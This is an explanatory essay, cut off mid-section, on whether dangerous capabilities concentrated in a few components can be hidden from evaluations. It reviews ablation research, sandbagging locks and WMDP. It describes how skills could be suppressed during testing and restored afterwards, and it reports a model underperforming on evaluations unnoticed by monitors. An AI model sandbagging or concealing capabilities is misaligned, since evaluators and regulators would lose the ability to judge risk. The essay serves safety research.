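# Can capabilities concentrated in few components hide from dangerous-capability evaluations?

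## What a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is taken to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release, and government institutes and specialist firms run others. A high score usually leads to stricter safeguards. Developers and regulators tend to conclude from a low score that the model lacks the skill and doesn't need those safeguards.

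That conclusion holds only if the model showed what it can do. Some skills in language models depend on a small share of the network's parts. Someone, or some quirk of training, might therefore switch off a dangerous skill during the test, and a small edit or a brief round of further training might bring it back afterwards. How realistic this is depends on where in the network the skill is located, what suppresses it and how the test tries to elicit it.

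### The tests and the decisions that rest on them

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer specifies a harm, builds a proxy task that resembles the harm or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the harm itself. Elicitation means any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance, from careful prompting to retraining. Mistakes in elicitation nearly always lower the estimate of risk, while mistakes in choosing the proxy can raise or lower it.

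OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, shows how a score becomes a decision. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and Critical if it could either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative mark on three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. On one Critical test, which asks the model to predict how well altered viral shells will package, Astra scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI kept the High safeguards in place and did not treat the model as Critical in biology. In cybersecurity, Astra did reach Critical, and OpenAI tightened its controls even for internal use.

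Outside organisations contributed to the assessment. The nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biological skills, the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined abilities that could help the model evade monitoring.

Other companies have written similar rules. Before its revision in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so the inference from low scores is also somewhat relevant to law.

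A low score on preliminary tests can also mean that a model is never tested with the methods most likely to reveal a hazardous skill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to run in-depth evaluations with fine-tuning and tools only if preliminary tests "cannot rule out" such a skill.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, identify the underlying premise, which is that a model is probably unable to do harm with a skill it never showed during testing. They reject this as a general rule because a failure proves much less than a success, which proves that the model has the skill. OpenAI grants part of the point in its own document, describing its evaluations as a lower bound that further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might exceed.

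### WMDP, a proxy for hazardous knowledge

Academic researchers cannot publish a test of how to make smallpox, so much of the experimental work relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first release had 4,157 questions (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The biology and chemistry parts now in use have 1,273 and 408 questions respectively, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

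The questions test dangerous knowledge by proxy. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled information and asked instead about its precursors, neighbours and components. For instance, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor of designing new ones, and a trigger mechanism is one component of a cyberweapon. They concluded that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to assist an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps that lead to a weapon.

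Later work supports the caution about high scores. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* records that openly available models already answer roughly 78 to 86% of the biology questions correctly. Some of that is test-taking skill. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models saw only the answer options, and all three still picked the right one for 405 of the biology items, almost a third. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the chemistry part does not assess whether a model would help someone in conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

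Hidden capabilities could undermine the other half of the lesson, that a low score means the model lacks the knowledge. That inference assumes the model would choose the right multiple-choice answer if it could.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give useful informal definitions of three terms in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the skill. The capability is *hidden* from a party that does not know any prompt that draws it out, although such a prompt exists.

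Their example is translating single French words into English. Suppose a model translates badly when a tester simply lists the words, but well when the prompt asks it to imitate a professional translator. The model has the skill in both cases, but it is hidden only from testers who don't think of the second prompt. If the prompt had to include a French–English dictionary, good translations would be no evidence that the model had the skill.

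Under this definition, it is very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because the prompt that would reveal it may be hard to find. The definition also deliberately excludes capabilities that only further training would bring out. That suits a model that people can reach only through a company's website, but it is too narrow for one whose files anyone can download and retrain. For that kind of model, it is more useful to call a capability "hidden" if the model has it and the tester's methods fail to show it. To study hidden capabilities under controlled conditions, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a given string.

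### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the numbers and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. Because every layer reads the same stream, a much later layer can use a signal that an early layer added.

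Inside each layer, *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. A head at one token assigns weights to the tokens before it and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model often used in this research, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. The other half of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or *MLP*, processes each position separately. Its units, called *neurons*, respond more or less strongly to patterns in the stream. Some models replace the single MLP with many parallel ones, called *experts*, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

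A component is any part of a model that a researcher can single out, such as an attention head, a neuron, an expert or a direction in the residual stream. A direction is a weighted combination of the residual stream's numbers that may track one thing, such as whether the model is about to answer honestly.

*Weights* are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while the model runs. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes for each input. Tampering with activations leaves the stored file unchanged, so the edit lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. The standard way to find out what a component does is *ablation*, which means switching the component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and seeing what the model can no longer do.

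Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a version that uses less compute. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A developer can store the correction, called an adapter, in a small separate file and attach or detach it.

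### Three things that can be concentrated

Concentration is the degree to which performance in a domain depends on a small share of the components. The term is ambiguous unless we specify what the components are for.

The *capability* itself may be concentrated, meaning that the model needs a few particular components to perform the skill. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) report such attention heads for mathematics and for writing code in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

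A *lock* is a learned mechanism that suppresses a capability under some condition and leaves it usable otherwise. It can be far more concentrated than the skill it suppresses. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, installed several kinds of lock in three open models. (A model organism is a model deliberately given an unwanted behaviour so that researchers can study it.) In most cases, the signal to answer badly ran along a single direction of the residual stream, while the information needed for the answer lay elsewhere. However, one kind of lock was spread through a band of layers.

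A test may also depend on only a few components to reach the capability. Bair and colleagues found an example while looking for the heads behind WMDP scores. In two small models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, ablating one head cut accuracy to roughly the 25% expected from guessing, both on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge in a very similar format. Average performance on three other language tests held up. They found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model. A single head is unlikely to store virology, computer security and the rest of an academic curriculum, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it serves the format of the questions. Their reading is plausible but incomplete, because the three other tests also offer answer choices, so the head must serve something narrower than multiple choice in general. Open-ended questions about the same facts would show whether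 the models still had the knowledge.

The same operation, switching off a few components, has quite different effects in these cases:

| What the components serve | Test score after ablation | Skill in other uses |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | Falls | Lost as well |
| A lock that is active during the test | Rises | Available without the unlocking condition |
| The route used by the test format | Falls | May survive in other formats |

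An ablation that lowers a WMDP score therefore does not establish, without further tests, that hazardous knowledge sits in the ablated part.

### Four sources of suppression

The *developer* may suppress a capability, often for good reasons. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and refusals lower scores. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. For some tests, the company also uses a helpful-only model, a version it has not trained to refuse. A developer may also suppress a capability to deceive auditors. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may train models specifically to subvert these evaluations.

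Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, may also originate in the model itself. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates underperformance that someone instructs or trains from the kind that emerges from a model's own learned objectives. The second kind is harder to study because nobody knows in advance where to look. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing, but the company had pushed the model to evade them, so the finding is little evidence that Astra is inclined to do so. Redwood Research also lists less strategic causes, such as a leftover aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating humans where another approach would work better. It calls underperformance "concentrated" when it is confined to a few tasks, which is different from dependence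 on a few components.

*Incomplete unlearning* can suppress a capability without anyone intending to hide it, so the developer sincerely believes the low score. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge or a skill from a finished model. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with WMDP, and reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple classifiers trained on the activations could recover the removed knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues were more sceptical, citing a growing body of work in which such techniques only hide what they were supposed to remove.

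Finally, *weak elicitation* by the tester produces low scores even when nothing in the model works against the test. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws in one cybersecurity benchmark. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test records and the score better elicitation would reach. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim which omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration.

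### Why concentration alone hides nothing

Suppose a skill depends on five attention heads and somebody zeroes them before a test. The model fails the test, and it will be just as unable to help a terrorist the next day, so the low score is correct. The score is misleading only if something later restores the heads, such as a developer releasing a second version, a user fine-tuning the weights, or a trigger phrase in the prompt.

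Concentration can make a capability easier both to hide and to restore. Switching off five attention heads is easier than switching off five hundred and does less of the collateral damage that might make a tester suspicious, and the edit that restores them can be small. But an auditor who can inspect the model's internals also has a small target and can use the same edit. Hiding therefore works only if whoever restores the capability has something the tester lacks, such as a password, better training examples, or a copy of the original weights. The copy is the hardest case for an auditor, because if a developer has cut the relevant part out of the file and kept it elsewhere, no search of the remaining file will find it.

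Barnett and Thiergart state that testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They consider this achievable in principle for misuse by humans, but much harder once a model's weights are public and attackers have nearly the same access as testers.

To compare restoration methods, Tan and colleagues measure *recovery*, the share of the gap between suppressed and full accuracy that an intervention closes:

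R = (accuracy after intervention − suppressed accuracy) / (full accuracy − suppressed accuracy)

If a model scores 30% when suppressed, 80% at full strength and 75% after an intervention, then R = (75 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.9. A value of 0 means the intervention did not change the suppressed score, and 1 means it raised the score to its full-strength level.

R can overstate recovery on multiple-choice tests. Some locks are made by training a model to pick wrong answers, which can push its score well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If a model scores 5% when locked and 80% when unlocked, an intervention that only disrupts the lock, so that the model guesses at random, gives R = (25 − 5) / (80 − 5), or about 0.27, even though it recovers no knowledge.

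The formula also requires the model's full accuracy, which experimenters know because they installed the lock themselves. If an intervention raises an unfamiliar model's score from 30% to 50%, a tester who doesn't know its full accuracy cannot tell whether the gap has closed or more than half of it remains.

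## Ablation studies of how concentrated capabilities are

Switching off a few components can hide a skill only if the skill depends on a few components. Ablation is the most direct way to check for this dependence in models that nobody has altered to hide anything. Researchers have ablated attention heads, neurons and experts, and found strong concentration for arithmetic and writing code, but little for hazardous knowledge.

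### Searching for the heads behind a skill

The simplest search switches off one head at a time and records how far accuracy falls. To find five important heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher would test the model 1,024 times, leave off the head whose removal lowered accuracy most, and repeat until five were found, which takes 5,120 tests. Bair and colleagues needed as few as 100 tests because they switched off many heads at once and then worked out how much each one contributed to the drop in accuracy.

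For mathematics in this model, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.
2. Draw up 100 random lists of heads, each naming about 2% of them, or roughly 20. Balance the lists so that every head appears about equally often.
3. For each list, set the outputs of the named heads to zero and record the model's accuracy on the 100 problems.
4. Fit a regression that estimates each head's effect on accuracy, and rank the heads by how much their loss hurts.
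5. Switch off the top five together and measure accuracy on the full GSM8K test and on unrelated benchmarks.

The regression in step 4 has more unknowns than data. Let M be the number of tests and N the number of heads. The vector y holds the M recorded accuracies, and x holds the N unknown effects. Φ is a table with one row per test and one column per head, containing a 1 wherever that test switched that head off and a 0 elsewhere. β₀ is the accuracy with nothing switched off. The estimate is

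x̂ = argmin over x of (1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term measures how far the predicted accuracies are from the recorded ones. The second adds up the absolute values of all the effects and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, which pushes most of the estimated effects to exactly zero. Statisticians call this regression the Lasso. A strongly negative estimated effect for a head means accuracy falls when the head is off.

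The method assumes *sparsity* and *additivity*. Sparsity means that only a small number k of the N heads matter much for the task. If this holds, the number of tests needed grows only in proportion to k log(N/k), which is far smaller than N. Additivity means that the damage from switching off several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from switching off each one alone. The regression treats any interaction between heads as noise.

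Additivity fails when two heads do the same job and either is enough. Switching off only one doesn't hurt performance, so only a test that switches off both would reveal them. If each list contains 2% of the heads, a given pair appears together on about one list in 2,500, and 100 lists will almost certainly miss it. The one-at-a-time search has the same weakness. These searches can therefore show that a skill is concentrated, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that the skill is spread out.

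### Mathematics, code and swearing

Switching off the top five heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 percentage points on average, from 78.5% to about 38%. The model's average on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point. The four benchmarks were HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday description continues), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU. Switching off five heads chosen at random lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points.

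The result does not seem to depend on a single dataset or ablation method. Ablating the same heads lowered the score on a separate set of plain arithmetic problems by 60.2 points, and ablating heads that Bair and colleagues found using the arithmetic problems lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. When they replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero, the GSM8K score still fell by 36.3 points.

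Two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, account for most of the damage. Removing just these two lowered the score by about 35 points. Earlier interpretability research found that when the model adds two numbers, one of these heads attends mainly to the first number and the other to the second. The pair may therefore fetch the inputs to a calculation that other parts carry out. The other three heads in the top five are much less certain. With 100 tests, only a third of the top five matched those from a one-at-a-time search.

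The heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly. A developer could still hide a skill such as arithmetic by breaking only one necessary step. But copying five heads would not transfer the skill to another model, because they are useless without the rest of the network.

Results for other skills varied. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.7 points, while a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 36.0% to exactly zero after losing five of its 1,920 heads. The Qwen model would also score zero if it still wrote sensible code but in a form the grading software could not run.

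The swearing test is similarly ambiguous. Llama-3.1-8B produced 80% fewer swear words when prompted for them. The model may have lost the vocabulary or become more inclined to decline, and a count of swear words cannot distinguish the two.

### Parts that every skill needs

A drop in one score is evidence of domain concentration only if other scores hold up. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers, whose removal damages many skills. They excluded these heads from the rankings above. Removing one from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B reduced mathematics scores to nearly zero. The model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning, and it answered every MBPP programming exercise with a function that checks whether a number is prime.

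Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found even smaller sets of indispensable parts. They added noise to a model's input, ranked neurons by how strongly their activations changed, and switched off the top-ranked ones until the model broke down. Switching off three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 10 to 22,400 and reduced its scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. In the smaller Gemma-7B, switching off three neurons raised perplexity by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

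These neurons would be useless for hiding a dangerous skill, because evaluators would not mistake a model that cannot produce a sentence for a safe one. But they do show that removing several components together can have a far larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone. Removing any three of Llama-3.2-3B's four critical neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to at most 30, while removing all four raised it to about 387,000.

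### Does concentration grow with model size?

Bair and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that larger models localize skills more strongly. The conclusion would matter for evaluations because the models that worry governments are mostly much larger than the ones in this study. The table gives each model's accuracy before ablation and the average drop in accuracy after removing its five top-ranked heads, in percentage points and as a share of the original accuracy.

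| Model | GSM8K before | Points lost | Share lost | MBPP before | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | 32.2% | 6.9 | 21% |
| Llama 3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | 46.2% | 10.4 | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | 58.4% | 11.7 | 20% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | 53.6% | 49.0 | 91% |
| Qwen 7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | 37.6% | 34.9 | 93% |
| Qwen 14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | 36.0% | 36.0 | 100% |

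In mathematics, the Llama models fit the claim only if we measure the loss in percentage points, and even then the loss stops growing at 3 billion parameters. The smallest Llama model started at 32.9%, so it could not have lost 40 points. As a share of original accuracy, the loss shrinks as the Llama models get larger. The Qwen models show no trend by either measure. Their loss rises from 31.7 points to 60.5 and then drops to 23.3. The largest Qwen model also started with a lower score than the smallest, which suggests that the test did not bring out its full ability.

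The best argument that capabilities are more concentrated in larger models is that five heads are a smaller share of a larger model's heads. They make up about 1% of the heads in the smallest Llama model, 0.5% in the largest, and 0.26% in the largest Qwen model. If ablating a smaller share of the heads does similar damage, the capability is more concentrated. But three sizes in each of two families are too few to establish a trend, let alone one that extends to frontier models.

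### WMDP and the multiple-choice head

None of these skills is dangerous in itself, so the most relevant experiment is the one on WMDP. Bair and colleagues found only weak localization in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads that ranked highest for biology lowered the WMDP biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%, less than the 1.0-point drop on general benchmarks. Chemistry fell by 3.2 points and cybersecurity by 2.6. No search method produced a large drop, including the slow method of testing heads one at a time. Even the weak effects were not specific to a subject, as one head in the last layer appeared in the rankings for both biology and cybersecurity.

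The two smaller Llama models behaved quite differently, since each depended on the single head whose loss reduces WMDP and MMLU to guessing. The full scores show how selective the damage was:

| Test | Llama 3B, before and after | Llama 1B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5% → 23.4% | 56.5% → 26.0% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1% → 24.8% | 43.6% → 26.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7% → 25.6% | 36.4% → 22.4% |
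| MMLU | 60.4% → 23.7% | 45.9% → 24.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.4% → 46.8% | 38.1% → 38.0% |
| HellaSwag | 70.5% → 69.0% | 60.7% → 61.0% |
| BoolQ | 78.4% → 73.0% | 69.5% → 68.0% |
| GSM8K | 65.7% → 64.4% | 32.9% → 34.0% |

The nearly unchanged score on ARC-Challenge, which also tests science, suggests that the head does not store hazardous knowledge. Its position in the first layer also suggests this, because no earlier layer has computed anything and a head there has access only to the tokens and their positions. Such a head can detect that a token is the letter B at the start of a line, but it cannot look up how a toxin works.

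Bair and colleagues call it a "knowledge-based multiple-choice" head. MMLU and WMDP normally print four lettered options and score the letter the model picks. The standard versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag do not print the options, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option's text. If Bair and colleagues used these formats, the head may more precisely be described as helping the model match an answer to its letter. In that case, the model would still have the knowledge without the head.

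A result from the 8-billion-parameter model fits this explanation, although that model has no head of the same kind. Removing one of its universal heads lowered its score by 77.2 points on GSM8K, 47.8 on HellaSwag and 32.8 on ARC-Challenge, but its scores on the lettered tests, MMLU and the three WMDP tests, moved by less than half a point. This reverses the pattern in the other model, where performance failed on the lettered tests but held up on the others. Lettered tests therefore seem likely to depend on a partly separate route through the network.

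In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how much they contribute to a model's computation on different kinds of text. Two samples of multiple-choice questions from the same category shared 67% of their top neurons on average, and two samples of open-ended tasks shared 61%. Samples in different formats shared only 35%, even within the same category of content. A model therefore uses rather different neurons for the same subject when the format changes.

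Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical terms. When they removed the 20 attention heads and MLPs that individually best predicted the right answer, the model's accuracy at choosing a definition from five options fell from 76.1% to chance. On a yes/no task about whether a word was jargon, removing the best predictors lowered accuracy no more than removing random components. Keng and Sun suggest that a separate circuit in the later layers may format the answers. The yes/no result is limited evidence, because the model scored only 58.8% before any components were removed, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

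Open-ended versions of the WMDP questions would settle the matter for the small Llama models, but Bair and colleagues did not report any. A complementary test would use lettered questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as asking for the colour of a box the prompt describes as blue. A model that fails such questions has a problem with lettered options, regardless of what it knows about biology. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a task of this kind for another purpose.

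This example shows how a tiny edit could defeat a standard proxy for dangerous knowledge. The deception would be easy to catch, though, by comparing the hazardous-knowledge score with a score on harmless questions in the same format. An evaluator who also ran MMLU, for example, would see that the model solves word problems normally but guesses on every exam. To pass that check, a developer would need to find a pathway that the model uses only for hazardous questions, and these studies did not find one.

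### Neurons, experts and single facts

Heads are fairly large units, so a skill that looks spread across many heads might still depend on a small set of neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such sets in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

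Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues quickly estimated how much each neuron matters by multiplying the change in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with those from the alternative problem, and tested the model on the other tasks.

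Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks from other domains. The effect was largest for formal reasoning (32.0 points within the domain and 3.0 outside it) and smallest for social reasoning (7.9 and 2.0). Switching the neurons off instead of swapping their activations gave similar results. This is good evidence that large models use different neurons for different broad kinds of thinking. But 0.1% of the neurons in such a model is hundreds or thousands of neurons, and "formal reasoning" is much broader than a skill such as designing a pathogen. A developer who used these neurons to hide a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks might well ruin its arithmetic too.

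In six mixture-of-experts models, Zhou and colleagues found neurons specialized by domain, but these were scattered over many experts, and most of those experts also held neurons for other domains. They scored each neuron by the size of its activation, the weight the router gives its expert, and the strength of its output connections. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of their top-scoring neurons (the top 6.25%), compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. On average, 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the domain-specific neurons. Removing a skill such as biology would be easy if a single expert handled it, but in these models removing whole experts would also remove neurons for other domains.

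A single fact can depend on very few experts, which differ from fact to fact. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more in languages where it answered correctly than in languages where it failed. They then switched off at most 25 of these experts, out of roughly 6,000, and asked the question again.

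Switching off the experts important for a question made 48.0% of previously correct answers wrong in GLM-4.5-Air and 35.5% in Qwen3-30B. Switching off the experts for a different question made only about 7% wrong, barely more than switching off random experts, so the important experts were mostly specific to one fact. They were also spread over many layers. Turning them up did not help the models answer correctly in the languages where they had failed, so the experts, like the mathematics heads, are necessary but not sufficient.

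These figures probably overstate how concentrated factual knowledge is. The method works only for facts a model recalls in some languages but not others, and Bandarkar and colleagues had much less success with facts the model knew in more than 80% of the languages. Between 3 and 4% of wrong answers also became right after the ablation, which suggests models sometimes reach a fact by another path when the usual one is blocked. For GLM-4.5-Air, the ablation removed the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions.

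This may explain why WMDP knowledge was so hard to localize in Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark's questions draw on many separate facts, and if each fact depends on its own small set of components, no five heads will account for the model's overall performance. Arithmetic problems, by contrast, all require the same few operations. Dangerous capabilities involve both knowledge and procedures, and the procedures may be easier to switch off.

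### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Interpretability researchers call a set of components that together carry out a task a *circuit*. Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should have two properties that ablation studies often fail to check. It should be *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same components matter across examples of the task, and *specific*, meaning that removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

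They measured specificity as a gap between two losses:

specificity gap = (loss on task A after removing A's circuit) − (average loss on task A after removing another task's circuit)

One study tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science. For each example, it selected the top 10% of components with two automated methods, and it kept the components that appeared in at least half of a task's examples. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent across examples. The median share of an example's circuit that belonged to this common set was 89% or 78%, depending on the method. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more harm than removing another task's circuit with one method, and 5.4 points more with the other, so removing the addition circuit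 harmed performance on science questions about as much as removing the science circuit did.

Circuits made of individual neurons showed the opposite pattern, with specificity gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points but a common set that covered only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A search for the neurons behind a dangerous skill that uses a few hundred questions may therefore find neurons that matter for those questions but miss much of what the model would use to answer a new one.

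The lack of specificity at the level of heads and MLPs seems to contradict Bair and colleagues, but the two studies removed very different components. Ten percent of the components in Llama-3.2-3B is about 70, many of them entire MLPs, whereas Bair and colleagues removed five attention heads after excluding the universal ones. Of the 17 components that all six circuits shared in that model, 14 were MLPs. Removing such large, general-purpose parts would be expected to damage every task. Addition was the one clear exception, and it agrees with the earlier result. Removing the components that belonged only to the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic looks unusually concentrated in both studies, so it is a poor guide to other capabilities.

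The circuit found for a task also depends heavily on the search method. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than one method's circuits for two different tasks. A claim that a capability resides in certain components is therefore hard to trust until an ablation has confirmed it on new questions and on unrelated tasks.

### Layers that compensate for a loss

Ablation can understate a component's importance if other parts of the network compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they switched off one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which teaches a network to cope with missing parts by randomly disabling some of them during training. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the score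 of the model's most likely next word, so the score can partly recover if those MLPs lower it less after an ablation.

Compensation does little to undermine findings that a skill is concentrated. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K still fell by 40 points after whatever repair took place, and a developer who wants to hide a skill cares about the loss that remains after any repair. Findings that a skill is diffuse are more open to doubt. Hazardous biology may look diffuse in that model because it is, or because a few heads handle it and a few others can replace them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to remove the likely substitutes together with the original heads, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

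Self-repair also makes it harder to hide a capability by ablation, because the test measures the output after the other layers have compensated. The developer would have to find and disable the backups too, which requires a larger edit and increases the risk of visible damage.

### Where a skill is and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that, for factual knowledge, editing the weights a localization method identifies is not always the most effective way to change what a model says. They point out that a successful edit at those weights does not show whether stronger localization predicts better edits, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another location would work better.

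This objection is weaker against ablation than against more delicate edits. Writing a new fact into a network works only if the rest of the network uses it correctly, while hiding a skill only requires breaking something. When setting five heads to zero makes the mathematics score collapse, the edit has worked. The objection does matter for restoration, because someone might bring back a suppressed skill by changing weights far from the ones the developer altered, and an auditor who checks only the original location could miss it. Removing the localized parts also does not guarantee that the skill is gone for good, which is one reason some researchers train models from the start to keep a domain in removable parts.

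Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, tried to restore an ability through a small part of a network. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developer had trained further on mathematics. It averaged 12.3% on science questions in nine languages, compared with 25.5% for a general-purpose version. The ability had deteriorated during the extra training and had not been deliberately hidden.

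Jin and colleagues ran both models on the same questions and compared the outputs of every *channel*, meaning a single number in the output of one of the network's weight matrices. The largest differences were in a small fraction of the channels. They then moved the weights behind those channels part of the way towards the sibling's values, which changed 4.73% of all parameters. The science score rose to 16.0%, which gives a recovery measure R of (16.0 − 12.3) / (25.5 − 12.3), or about 0.28. Brief fine-tuning alone reached 16.7% (R of about 0.33), and a somewhat larger transfer followed by the same fine-tuning reached 19.2% (R of about 0.52).

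In support of Hase and colleagues' point, the channels whose activity differed most between the two models were mostly not the ones whose weights differed most. The top 1% of each overlapped by only 4 to 6%, so an auditor comparing the models' weights would have been led to mostly different channels than one comparing their activity.

The overlaps suggest that the selected channels track language more than subject, although Jin and colleagues interpret them as specific to an ability. The top channels for mathematics and science in Arabic overlapped by 81%, while those for mathematics in English and in Arabic overlapped by only 25%. The transfer may have repaired the mathematics model's ability to respond properly in Thai or Swahili without restoring any knowledge of science. The science questions come from GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The general-purpose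 model did no better than that, and the mathematics model did much worse, presumably because it often failed to give a valid answer.

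## Models trained to keep a domain in removable parts

Ordinary training seems to spread hazardous knowledge too widely for anyone to remove it by switching off a few components. Developers can instead train a model to keep that knowledge in parts chosen in advance, which gives them a full version and a reduced version without those parts. They usually do this for safety. For example, a company could offer the full version, with its virology skills, to vetted researchers and the reduced version to everyone else. The two versions can score very differently on a dangerous-capability evaluation, so it matters which one the evaluators received.

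### Gradient routing

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software measures the *loss*, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token, and computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction each weight should move to lower the loss. Normally every weight moves. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made the movement depend on the text. In its simplest form, the change to a weight w after the model reads a text x is

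Δw = −η · m(w, x) · ∂L(x)/∂w

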